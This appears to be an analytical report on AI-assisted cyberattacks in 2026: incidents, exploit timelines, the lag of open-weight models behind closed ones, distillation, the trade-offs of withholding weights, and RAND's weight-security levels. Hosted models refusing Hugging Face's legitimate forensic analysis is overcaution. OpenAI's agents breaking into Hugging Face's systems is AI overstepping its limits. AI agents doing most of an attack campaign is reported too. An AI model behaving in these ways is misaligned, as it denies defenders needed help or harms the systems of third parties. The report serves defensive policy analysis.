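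It is unclear how much of this depended on AI. Nobody has publicly explained how the attackers stole the credential, which helped them more than all their password guessing. Huntress noticed that they went through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, and thought this looked like a script working from a list. A programmer could have written such a script without AI. Microsoft said that ARTEX sped up the search for targets, the password guessing and the misuse of application credentials. Most of the group's targeting across the wider campaign failed, but the group gained lasting privileged access at many organisations, according to CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says*.

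Restricting the backup service's access would have limited the damage whether or not the attackers used AI. Huntress saw them try to get into 16 tenants belonging to organisations in policy, trade and national security. The attempts failed because most of the targets did not use ConnectWise. ConnectWise could not see into its customers' tenants, so it could not tell any of them whether the attackers had got in. It also switched off Cloud Backup as a precaution, so customers could not restore their data until the service came back.

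### Whether break-ins are rising

The ConnectWise incident was one of several that led some in the security industry to call October 2026 "Black October". Reuters surveyed 16 firms that respond to break-ins, provide technology or sell insurance, and published the results on 30 November. Most reported large increases, and many put the rise between 30 and 100 percent, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). Kroll recorded 72 percent more incidents than in October 2025, and Booz Allen Hamilton 27 percent more. Cisco's count was more than double its average for 2026.

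Two other firms, Sophos and Huntress, said their October incident counts were the same as a year earlier, although Sophos billed 23 percent more hours. Rapid7 handled 41 percent more incidents, but the number of severe ones stayed level. Its vice-president, Christiaan Beek, said the increase had lasted all year and was wary of the idea that AI-assisted attackers were overwhelming defenders.

The survey is good evidence that many response firms were busier, but weaker evidence of how much AI increased attacks. The firms counted different things, including incidents, critical cases and calls for help, and compared them with different periods. Alarming news may also lead worried companies to call. The firms sell protection against the threat they were describing, but several were turning away paying customers, which is hard to explain as marketing.

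One story from the survey suggests that automation lets attackers break into companies faster than they can collect ransoms. The head of the Israeli firm Sygnia said that when an American company tried to pay a ransom, the criminals replied that they were too busy and would return when they had capacity.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used on the servers of up to 70 percent of websites. In October 2026 researchers used AI to find two long-hidden flaws in it that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, warned on 20 October that a critical fix was coming and released it the next day. CISA told everyone to install the fix immediately, and some European governments took their websites offline.

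Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that its network saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the hours before the announcement. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* (2026) reports that attempts rose to tens of thousands within 45 minutes of the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours and eventually millions. The early attempts suggest that knowledge of the flaws had spread beyond the people preparing the fix.

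On 23 October the security company CrowdStrike said it had seen testing, probing and failed attempts, but no successful exploitation, either in the wild or on its decoys. It explained that an attacker had to adapt the public demonstration code to each target's PHP version, application and supporting software (MeriTalk, 2026). CrowdStrike thought a universal exploit unlikely, but expected that attackers could build reliable ones for common configurations.

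CISA added both flaws to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog on 26 October and gave federal agencies three days to fix them. CrowdStrike saw millions of attempts but no confirmed success, because someone still had to adapt the exploit to each kind of server. The KEV listing is consistent with this, since the catalog accepts attempted exploitation as evidence. CrowdStrike's data covered only the first two days after the fix and only what one company could see. Within those limits, the case shows that AI can speed up discovery without speeding up every later stage as much.

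The delay helped only organisations that used it to protect their systems. CISA advised anyone running PHP 8.1 or earlier, which no longer receives fixes, to take those systems offline until they could update them. Many organisations also had to find out which of their products contained PHP. Installing the fix would not remove an intruder who was already inside, so federal agencies had to check for signs of a break-in as well.

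### How many disclosed flaws attackers use

Attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of the year's roughly 100,000 disclosed vulnerabilities by mid-November, according to Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck. That is about 1.4 percent, which supports fixing those vulnerabilities first.

Patching quickly can also cause problems. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. After a series of disruptions to banks, flights and other services that month, US officials and security experts suspected that hurried patching was partly to blame. But MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) reports that Rob Karas's team at CISA compared one week's outages with those of the previous 52 weeks and found them up only "a little bit". The disruptions drew attention because a few were very large.

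The share of disclosed flaws that attackers use can fall even as they use more flaws. Suppose researchers disclose 50,000 flaws in one year and attackers use 1,000 of them. The next year, researchers disclose 100,000 and attackers use 1,500. The share drops from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, although attackers are using 50 percent more flaws. AI tools that find flaws nobody would have attacked would lower the share without making attacks rarer.

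The count of exploited flaws is also a minimum. It leaves out exploitation that nobody noticed, and attackers had only had days to exploit the flaws disclosed in November. Organisations also apply different standards of evidence, which probably helps explain why VulnCheck's count is so much higher than Google's.

The ratio also doesn't measure damage. The two PHP flaws count as two of the 100,000, the same as two flaws in a program that hardly anyone uses. The ConnectWise attackers used a stolen credential, which has no CVE entry, in customers' tenants, so those break-ins would not appear in the ratio. A list of exploited flaws also covers only the past. The hospital can use it to see what attackers have already used against someone else, but the first victims of each flaw get no such warning.

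### A trend or a break

Meserole argued in June 2026 that the hacking abilities of the latest models continued a long trend and should not have surprised anyone. He noted that in early 2025 researchers predicted the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60 percent to 87 percent by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80 percent at the start of 2026, and Anthropic later reported 93 percent for Mythos. Meserole also listed real flaws that AI had found. In a 2024 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, an AI system found and fixed one in the SQLite database. Researchers at Berkeley used AI to find 15 previously unknown flaws in spring 2025, and Google's Big Sleep agent found about 20 that summer.

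The forecast is the better evidence, because the researchers made it in advance. But it concerned software engineering, which only partly overlaps with hacking. The three discovery counts came from different teams searching different software, so they can't establish a rate of growth. Anthropic and OpenAI are members of Meserole's organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, and AI developers might prefer the public to see their newest models as unsurprising. Even so, Meserole told Congress that the threat was real and that officials should have been better prepared for it.

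Much of the evidence for a break comes from after he testified. ARTEX appeared in July, the number of flaws disclosed that year passed double the 2025 total in November, and most of the firms in the Reuters survey had an exceptional October. There are also signs that models' capabilities have changed. Karas said that AI had recently taken control of a web application in a way that three of his testers, each with 20 years' experience, could not explain, but this is a single anecdote and his team had not finished investigating.

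Gradual improvement in an AI agent's ability can cause a sudden rise in completed attacks. In the simple model of a 32-step attack, an agent that succeeds at 90 percent of steps completes the attack about 3 percent of the time. This rises to 19 percent if it succeeds at 95 percent of steps, and to 52 percent if it succeeds at 98 percent. Someone who tracked only completed attacks would see very few and then many, even though the agent had improved gradually. Falling costs can have a similar effect. When the price of an attack drops below what small organisations are worth to a criminal, many of them become targets at about the same time, and a free tool such as ARTEX lets anyone attack at that lower price.

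Meserole is therefore probably right about the models' abilities, but attackers still changed how they used the models unusually fast in 2026. Even that change had precedents. In September 2025, a year before the ConnectWise campaign, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the company's Claude Code tool to attack about thirty organisations, with AI agents doing roughly 80 to 90 percent of the work. Beek's account of a year-long climb also fits a gradual rise better than a sudden one.

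Governments should measure how far AI models get through an attack, starting before any of them can finish it. In the same simple model, an agent that succeeds at 98 percent of steps would complete a 100-step attack only 13 percent of the time, while one that succeeds at 99 percent would complete it 37 percent of the time. Recording each step in a test could alert officials to that change early, but recording only whether the agent finished would give them little warning.

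## How AI capabilities spread, and how long defenders have

When a model first completes a long attack in a test, usually only its developer can run the model. Other developers and users gain the same ability later, a process researchers call capability diffusion. Defenders' head start is the time between their first access to an AI capability and attackers' access to a comparable one. In that time, the gateway company has to find and repair its flaws, and the hospital has to install the fixes.

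### How attackers gain a new capability

Attackers can gain a capability by at least six routes, and its first developer has little control over most of them.

| Route | How it works | What the first developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper training | Costs fall until many more groups can afford to train a comparable model. | Almost nothing. |
| Independent rediscovery | Another developer reaches the same ability through its own research. | Keep its methods secret. |
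| Open-weight release | A developer publishes a model's weights and anyone can download them. | Decline to publish its own. |
| Distillation | Someone trains a model on a stronger model's answers. | Find and block the accounts that collect the answers. |
| Paid access | Attackers rent the model, perhaps through false or stolen accounts. | Filter requests and close accounts. |
| Theft | An intruder copies the weights. | Protect its network beforehand. |

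Other developers can quickly match a new AI capability. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks soon after Anthropic's Mythos Preview did, and the institute concluded that the gains were not limited to one family of models. Anthropic could restrict Mythos but could not control what OpenAI built.

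Defenders could lose their whole head start if a provider's filters fail, because attackers can pay to use the frontier model itself. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that in May 2026 Google's threat analysts confirmed the first known case of criminals using AI to find a zero-day and build a working exploit for it. The criminals had used a frontier model, so they did not have to wait for a cheaper copy.

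### Cheaper training helps followers and leaders

In their account of why training gets cheaper and who benefits, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, break the process into two steps. A developer's money buys computing, and the computing produces a model with a certain performance. If i is the investment, f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance, then

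performance = f_a(f_h(i)).

Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Between 2006 and 2021, the amount of computing a dollar bought on AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition about every nine months. Together, these rates would halve the cost of a given result about every six and a half months. A model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $28 million a year later and $8 million after two years.

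Those rates are only a rough guide to models that can hack, because the second comes from image recognition. But the company Mosaic reported something similar for a language model, claiming to have matched OpenAI's GPT-3 two years later for a tenth of the price.

Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, in which more people can afford a given level of performance over time. There is also a performance effect, in which a developer that spends another $100 million gets a better model than before. By the time a criminal group can afford last year's model, the largest developers have a stronger one. These developers may be further ahead than the formula suggests, because they have raised their spending faster than others and stopped publishing many of their methods.

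The leaders' advantage shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which software could do with over 99 percent accuracy by the early 2000s, so later improvements hardly mattered. Attacks on n-days may have a similar ceiling. Once a cheap model can turn the gateway company's March patch into a reliable exploit, a better model adds little for an attacker targeting the unpatched hospital. Defenders' stronger models are more useful against undiscovered flaws, because defenders can use them to look for those flaws before attackers do.

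### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open-weight model with a closed one that performed about as well, then counts the months between their release dates. Two leading open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, trailed closed models by four to seven months. AISI's internal tests had put the gap at six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

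AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest were ones a data analyst might manage, and the hardest usually need ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

AISI also ran each model ten times on the 32-step simulated attack. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and was not among the best closed models even then. V4-Pro therefore probably lagged the best closed models by more than seven months on long attacks, and the headline range fits GLM-5.2 better. AISI gave these results less weight because it had only a few simulated networks.

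Price may matter as much as the lag. At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though the extra attempts would not help if V4-Pro always failed at the same step.

AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from tests of hacking alone. It also said it could not predict from the result whether open-weight models would match the large jumps it had seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI had not tuned its setup to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

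Later tests don't show the gap closing quickly. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights came out in July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest closed models. The Decoder reported that it still outperformed GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. His index combines tests differently from AISI's, so the two estimates do not establish a trend.

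Closed models have also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder simulated network with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). No person or AI was responding to intrusions, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind closed ones, a comparable open-weight model would appear between January and April 2027. AISI's warning about predictions applies to those dates too.

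### Distillation and the October 2026 bill

Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through about 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Next Web reports that MiniMax made more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000.

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused those companies and three others, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, of distilling American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), describes resellers called "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from. The agencies said that Moonshot AI had trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot then published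 Kimi K3's weights, so anyone who downloads them may benefit from that distillation.

The advisory is better evidence that the campaigns happened than of how much the companies gained from them. The agencies also listed GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 came out that August. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain the discrepancy. China has rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

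Distillation may also copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder suggested this as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results on exploits. Through distillation, a new model can learn only from the answers its makers collect, and a provider that refuses to write exploits gives them few examples.

Providers can look for accounts that are busy around the clock or new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies advised providers to alter their answers to suspected distillers, or switch them to a weaker model, without telling them. This could hurt honest customers. If the gateway company had AI agents checking its code all night, its account might look suspicious, and it could get worse security advice without knowing why. Watching accounts also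 wouldn't stop companies from buying records of other people's conversations, which Tom's Hardware describes as another source of training data.

Tiwari (2026) explains in *Learning or Extraction?* that American law offers only partial remedies. Copyright requires a human author, so it does not protect a model's answers. Trade secret law is a poor fit because providers give the answers to the public, although one appeals court held that using a bot to collect 43 million public insurance quotes was improper. A provider can sue a customer who breaks its terms, but the contract does not bind someone who buys the answers from that customer.

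On 22 October 2026, Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to work with industry to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. NIST would have 180 days to begin consulting companies and a year to publish the standards after developing them, but no deadline for the development itself, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. If NIST used all the time allowed and took six months to develop the standards, it would publish them two years after the bill became law. If open-weight models continued to trail closed ones by the present lag, they would pass today's closed models long before then.

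Other bills go beyond setting standards. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43 to 0 to approve the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill could lead to sanctions against companies that distil American models without permission. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, supported the bill's general framework but wanted a narrower definition of the offence and protection for legitimate research. A July bill would let developers cooperate against distillation and theft without breaking antitrust law, according to *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office. Cooperation would help because a distiller can spread its requests over several providers, none of which sees the whole campaign.

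### How much of the head start is left for patching

Defenders use part of any head start finding flaws and writing fixes. The time left for installing the fixes is therefore

time to install = head start − time to find and repair.

Suppose software makers need 90 days to find and repair the flaws that a new model can exploit. Operators then patch half of the remaining systems every 60 days. If the head start is H days, and H is at least 90, the share of systems still unpatched when attackers arrive is

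(1/2)^((H − 90)/60).

A head start of four months (120 days) leaves 30 days for installation, and about 71 percent of systems are still unpatched. Seven months (210 days) leaves 120 days, and the unpatched share falls to 25 percent. The table also shows what happens if defenders get another month, or if operators patch half of the remaining systems every 30 days instead of every 60. All the values are assumptions.

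| Head start | Time to patch half of what remains | Unpatched when attackers arrive | Unpatched 60 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 60 days | 71% | 35% |
| 5 months | 60 days | 50% | 25% |
| 4 months | 30 days | 50% | 13% |
| 7 months | 60 days | 25% | 13% |
| 8 months | 60 days | 18% | 9% |
| 7 months | 30 days | 6% | 2% |

If defenders have a four-month head start, adding a month or doubling the speed at which operators install patches would leave the same share of systems unpatched on the day attackers arrive. After that day, doubling the speed does better because operators keep patching at the faster rate. With a seven-month head start, doubling the speed is already better on the day attackers arrive, leaving 6 percent of systems unpatched, compared with 18 percent if defenders had an eighth month instead.

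But if finding and repairing flaws takes up the whole head start, every system is still unpatched when attackers arrive, no matter how fast the hospital can install fixes. Defenders then need a longer head start or faster repairs. Repairing flaws a day sooner helps as much as an extra day of head start, and software makers can do it without delaying anyone else's model.

The calculation is probably optimistic, because operators may never patch some systems and attackers may be able to use the models they already have to develop an attack from a published fix. Once a fix is out, the hospital's safe period for that flaw can end within days, even if open-weight models are still months behind.

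Defenders' head start can also differ from AISI's four to seven months. It is longer for those who get a model before its public release, and shorter when attackers steal the weights or get past a provider's filters.

### When withholding weights helps

Keeping a model's weights private may delay attackers, but it also delays defenders who could have used them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this trade-off mathematically and compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions.

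Commey separates sophisticated attackers, who can find a substitute for a restricted model, from opportunistic ones, who mostly use whatever is easy to get. The table lists the main variables. Their starting values are illustrative, and Commey did not estimate them from data.

| Variable | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| λ_S | Rate at which sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute | 0.95 a year (13 months on average) |
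| λ_D | Rate at which ordinary defenders obtain one | 0.70 a year (17 months on average) |
| μ | Rate at which selected defenders put protection in place | 2.5 a year (5 months on average) |
| q_S, q_D | Capability the model gives sophisticated attackers and defenders | 1.10 and 0.95 |
| η | Extra protection from having many independent defenders | 0.55 |
| m_O | Yearly harm from opportunistic attackers if the weights are open without safeguards | 0.62 |
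| δ, f | Share of that harm safeguards deter, and share of defensive work they obstruct | 0.62 and 0.13 |
| I | One-time cost of a release that nobody can undo | 0.38 with safeguards, 0.52 without |

Commey also includes yearly benefits, such as privacy and competition, and a discount rate ρ that gives later costs and benefits less weight. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards, so the safeguards deter only opportunistic attackers.

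At the starting rates, sophisticated attackers have a 61 percent chance of having a substitute after a year of restriction, and ordinary defenders have a 50 percent chance. Releasing the weights would raise both chances to 100 percent, a gain of 39 percentage points for the attackers and 50 for the defenders. But opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get the capability, would gain nearly 100 points.

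Restriction gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. That does not settle whether withholding helps, because release also brings in the opportunistic attackers and cannot be undone. In a simplified version of the model, release is better than controlled access by

A + (αq_S/ρ) × λ_S/(λ_S + ρ).

Here α is the harm from each unit of attackers' capability, and A, which may be negative, is the advantage of release if sophisticated attackers could never find a substitute. The second term grows with λ_S, because withholding achieves less when sophisticated attackers can soon get the capability elsewhere. Withholding helps when the whole expression is negative.

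With Commey's values of 1.1 for q_S and 0.35 for ρ, and assuming that α is 1 and A is −2, withholding helps if sophisticated attackers need more than about 20 months on average to find a substitute, and release is better if they need less. If A were −4, withholding would help however quickly they found one, because the second term cannot exceed about 3.1. If A were positive, release would always be better.

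Commey also worked out when early access gives selected defenders a real head start. They have to put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release at time τ. The chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

At the starting rates, a four-month window gives selected defenders about a 49 percent chance of deploying before attackers find a substitute, and a seven-month window about 63 percent. Delaying public release further cannot raise the chance above 72 percent, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first. Faster deployment raises that limit.

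With the starting values, early access followed by release ranked first, narrowly ahead of open weights with safeguards. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values. Open weights with safeguards ranked first in 43.6 percent of them, early access in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 percent. These percentages are not probabilities that each policy is right. Controlled access ranked first 32.3 percent of the time when Commey widened the ranges of values, but only 7.7 percent when he narrowed them.

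Commey says the available data cannot settle the choice. Nobody has measured how long sophisticated attackers take to find a substitute, or how long defenders take and what it costs them. It is also unknown how quickly defenders turn access into working protection, how much harm would come from attackers whom only a public release would enable, how much protection wider participation adds, and how often providers' filters block legitimate defensive work. AISI's lag does not supply any of these figures, because it measures the months between release dates, not the months until a particular group can use a model.

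### The case that open weights also serve defenders

An open-weight model can help defenders because it runs on their own machines. They can adapt it, keep confidential files away from the provider, and go on using it if the provider withdraws a service. Researchers can also study the model itself, as some AISI staff do.

Running an AI model on its own machines helped Hugging Face investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its staff wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents. They first tried hosted models, which refused, apparently because their safeguards mistook the attack commands and exploit code for a request for help with hacking. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company.

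The incident shows that filters can obstruct a legitimate defender during an urgent response. It doesn't show how often this happens, or how much GLM-5.2 improved the response, since nobody ran a matched comparison. Hugging Face recommended that hosted services keep their safeguards and that defenders have a tested model ready on their own machines.

Small operators may benefit less from open weights than this suggests. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips to run Kimi K3, far more than a hospital with two network staff could manage. A smaller model might run on equipment the hospital could afford, but someone would still have to check its findings and install the fixes. The hospital is more likely to benefit if the gateway company or a security contractor uses the model on its behalf. Criminals can also rent the necessary computing, and they don't have to protect every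 machine they examine.

Commey points out that a developer's preference is not a reliable guide to whether it should restrict access to a model or publish the weights. A company that sells access profits from restriction whether or not it makes anyone safer, and a company that publishes weights may gain users while others bear the harm from misuse. A separate reason to delay release when the evidence is poor is that a developer can publish weights later but can't take them back, though waiting hurts the defenders who are left without access.

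Some defenders could get help without a public release. Commey suggests that critical-infrastructure operators and national incident responders could run a vetted model on their own machines, and its weights need not be published. Or providers could offer identified responders an emergency mode that refuses fewer requests. Each use would be tied to a particular incident and logged in tamper-evident records. An intruder with a responder's stolen password could misuse this mode, so Commey would require providers to test it against stolen credentials before offering it.

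## How weak security at AI developers undermines other controls

Theft of a model's weights can end the head start that early access gives defenders. If software makers with early access need 90 days to find and fix the flaws the model can exploit, an intruder who copies the weights on day 30 can start looking for the same flaws two months before the fixes are ready.

### What a stolen copy defeats

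Restricted release works through accounts on the developer's servers, but an intruder who runs a stolen copy of the model on his own machines doesn't need an account. The developer can't monitor him either, because it receives none of his requests, so it can't see that he is writing exploits or cut off his access. He can also retrain the copy to stop refusing requests, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights.

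Export controls on chips are meant to stop a rival country from training comparable models. According to RAND (2024), training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU-year is one AI chip working for a year) and reportedly cost $78 million. A thief gets the trained model without spending either. He still needs chips to run it, but far fewer. Moonshot AI recommends 64 for its Kimi K3, which amounts to 64 GPU-years for each year of use. Export controls would therefore still limit how many copies he could run at once, which matters if he wants thousands of agents working in parallel.

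A negotiated pause depends on keeping the model from anyone outside the agreement. If the leading developer is six months ahead, it can agree to stop training for six months while it improves its safeguards, without being overtaken. But if a rival that never joined the agreement copies the weights on the first day, it catches up immediately and can train the model further while the developer waits. Developers that fear such a theft have less reason to agree to a pause.

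According to RAND, a thief who has a model's weights needs only two more things, the model's architecture (how its parts fit together) and computing power. He may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. RAND estimated the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), so $1 million would pay for at least 200 billion tokens, or about 150 billion words. (RAND also gives the cost as $0.0065 per word, which should be per thousand words.) In practice, the thief also needs engineers who can make a large model run across many chips. Companies that host open-weight models employ such engineers, so a state or a rich criminal group could probably hire some.

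A stolen copy doesn't get weaker with age, but its advantage over models that anyone can download shrinks. If open-weight models match a closed model's hacking ability four to seven months after its release, a thief who copies it on release day has an advantage for that long, and one who copies it three months earlier has seven to ten months. The copy also falls behind the newest models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, cite estimates that the computing used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year and that better algorithms make a given amount of computing three times as effective each year. Together, these increase effective computing about fifteenfold a year. A year-old copy would be a poor substitute for the newest model, but it would still work against a hospital that had not fixed year-old flaws.

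### RAND's attackers and security levels

To work out how someone might steal weights, RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and searched for real attacks on other kinds of systems. It identified 38 attack vectors (ways of getting closer to the weights) in nine categories and found real-world examples of the vast majority. An attacker could exploit a flaw, steal a password, find a badly protected second copy, bribe an employee, tamper with a supplier's product or break into the building.

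The breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A patch for the flaw had been available for more than two years. An AI developer can lose its model weights through the same ordinary neglect that leaves a hospital's gateway open to attack.

RAND then defined five classes of attacker by the size of the operation they could mount, and a security level for stopping each one.

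| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, fairly frequent software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Copy-resistant software for working with the weights, two independent layers of security |
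| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Insiders belong with the syndicates although they have far less money, because they already have access and cost about as much to defend against.

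The number of layers matters because an attacker has to get through all of them. If a state's team gets through any one layer half the time, it gets through two layers one time in four, four layers one time in 16 and eight layers one time in 256. These odds hold only if the layers fail independently. If one administrator's password opens three of the eight layers, those three count as one, and the developer has six.

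States can also try repeatedly. RAND's experts rated the chance that a single operation would succeed, but the most capable countries can run more than 100 SL4-class operations every year. If 20 such operations targeted one developer and each had an independent 5 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 64 percent.

Limits on the rate of outgoing data can slow the theft of model weights because the files are so large. A two-terabyte file takes about half an hour to send at a gigabyte a second, but 23 days at a megabyte a second, which gives someone time to notice. The slower rate still allows about 250,000 tokens of text a second. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both views may be partly right, since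 a popular service sends out far more than a megabyte a second and its engineers need to move whole copies of the weights between data centres.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on what it takes to stop a state. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a state operation given top priority. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most. RAND's levels are therefore organised expert judgement rather than measurements of how often defences hold. That judgement may also be too optimistic, because states keep their best methods secret. RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5.

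### Ideas are harder to guard than weights

A rival that can't get the weights may settle for the methods used to develop them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these algorithmic insights: techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers they prefer. Anyone who had learned of it before publication could have used it to improve every model they trained afterwards.

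A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of its staff. Limiting outgoing data does little to protect insights, because an important idea may fit into a few sentences. Participants in the RAND study's workshop said that some of the most valuable insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The study lists 44 attack vectors, including six specific to insights, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder, recruiting a former employee, or getting a researcher to reveal information in conversation. Experts judged that even amateurs could exploit several of the vectors, including exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

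Stolen model weights can be used immediately, but they provide only one model. A stolen algorithmic insight can improve many generations of models, though only for someone with the chips, data and engineers to train them. If better algorithms triple the value of computing each year, a company that learned a year's worth of a rival's methods could get about three times as much from its existing chips. This would weaken export controls on chips even if none were smuggled.

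DeepSeek's models show how much computing good methods can save. V3 and R1 competed with leading American models on several tests, though they reportedly took about a tenth of the computing to train. The often quoted cost of $5.6 million covered only V3's final training run, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the case to illustrate the value of algorithms, not to allege that DeepSeek stole them.

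The main remedy in one five-level security proposal is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the research so that each person sees only what they need. At the second level this is an informal habit. The third adds formal lists of who may see what, and the fourth uses encryption to separate the compartments, so that a planted employee can reach only one. At the fifth, nobody works across the most sensitive compartments, and staff may face travel restrictions and live on site. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase can undo this by showing a researcher material from someone else's compartment.

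A developer doesn't have to protect its weights and its insights equally. It might choose the fourth security level for the weights and the second for the insights if it thinks spies are mainly after the weights. The RAND study takes no position on which insights should be secret, because publishing some of them helps science and useful applications.

### What SL5 requires and why it takes years

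In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with government specialists and security engineers from AI developers, published a first draft of a standard for the highest security level. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is written mainly for a developer close to automating its own research, when states would have the strongest reasons to steal or sabotage its models.

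The developer would work on a network with no outside connection. Inside it, the weights would stay in even more isolated areas called weight enclaves, where only tested and digitally signed code could run. Each enclave would occupy a single building, and its outgoing link would have too little bandwidth to carry the weights. Anything too large for the link would have to travel on encrypted disks. The draft acknowledges that this might rule out training one model across several distant sites, as developers do now.

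The buildings would follow the US government's standard for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. They would normally have no windows and would allow no wireless devices. Chips give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing, so the walls and the racks that hold the weight enclaves' machines would be shielded. The racks would reduce a signal by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of its power. Only people with the highest of five levels of vetting could enter unescorted, and always in pairs.

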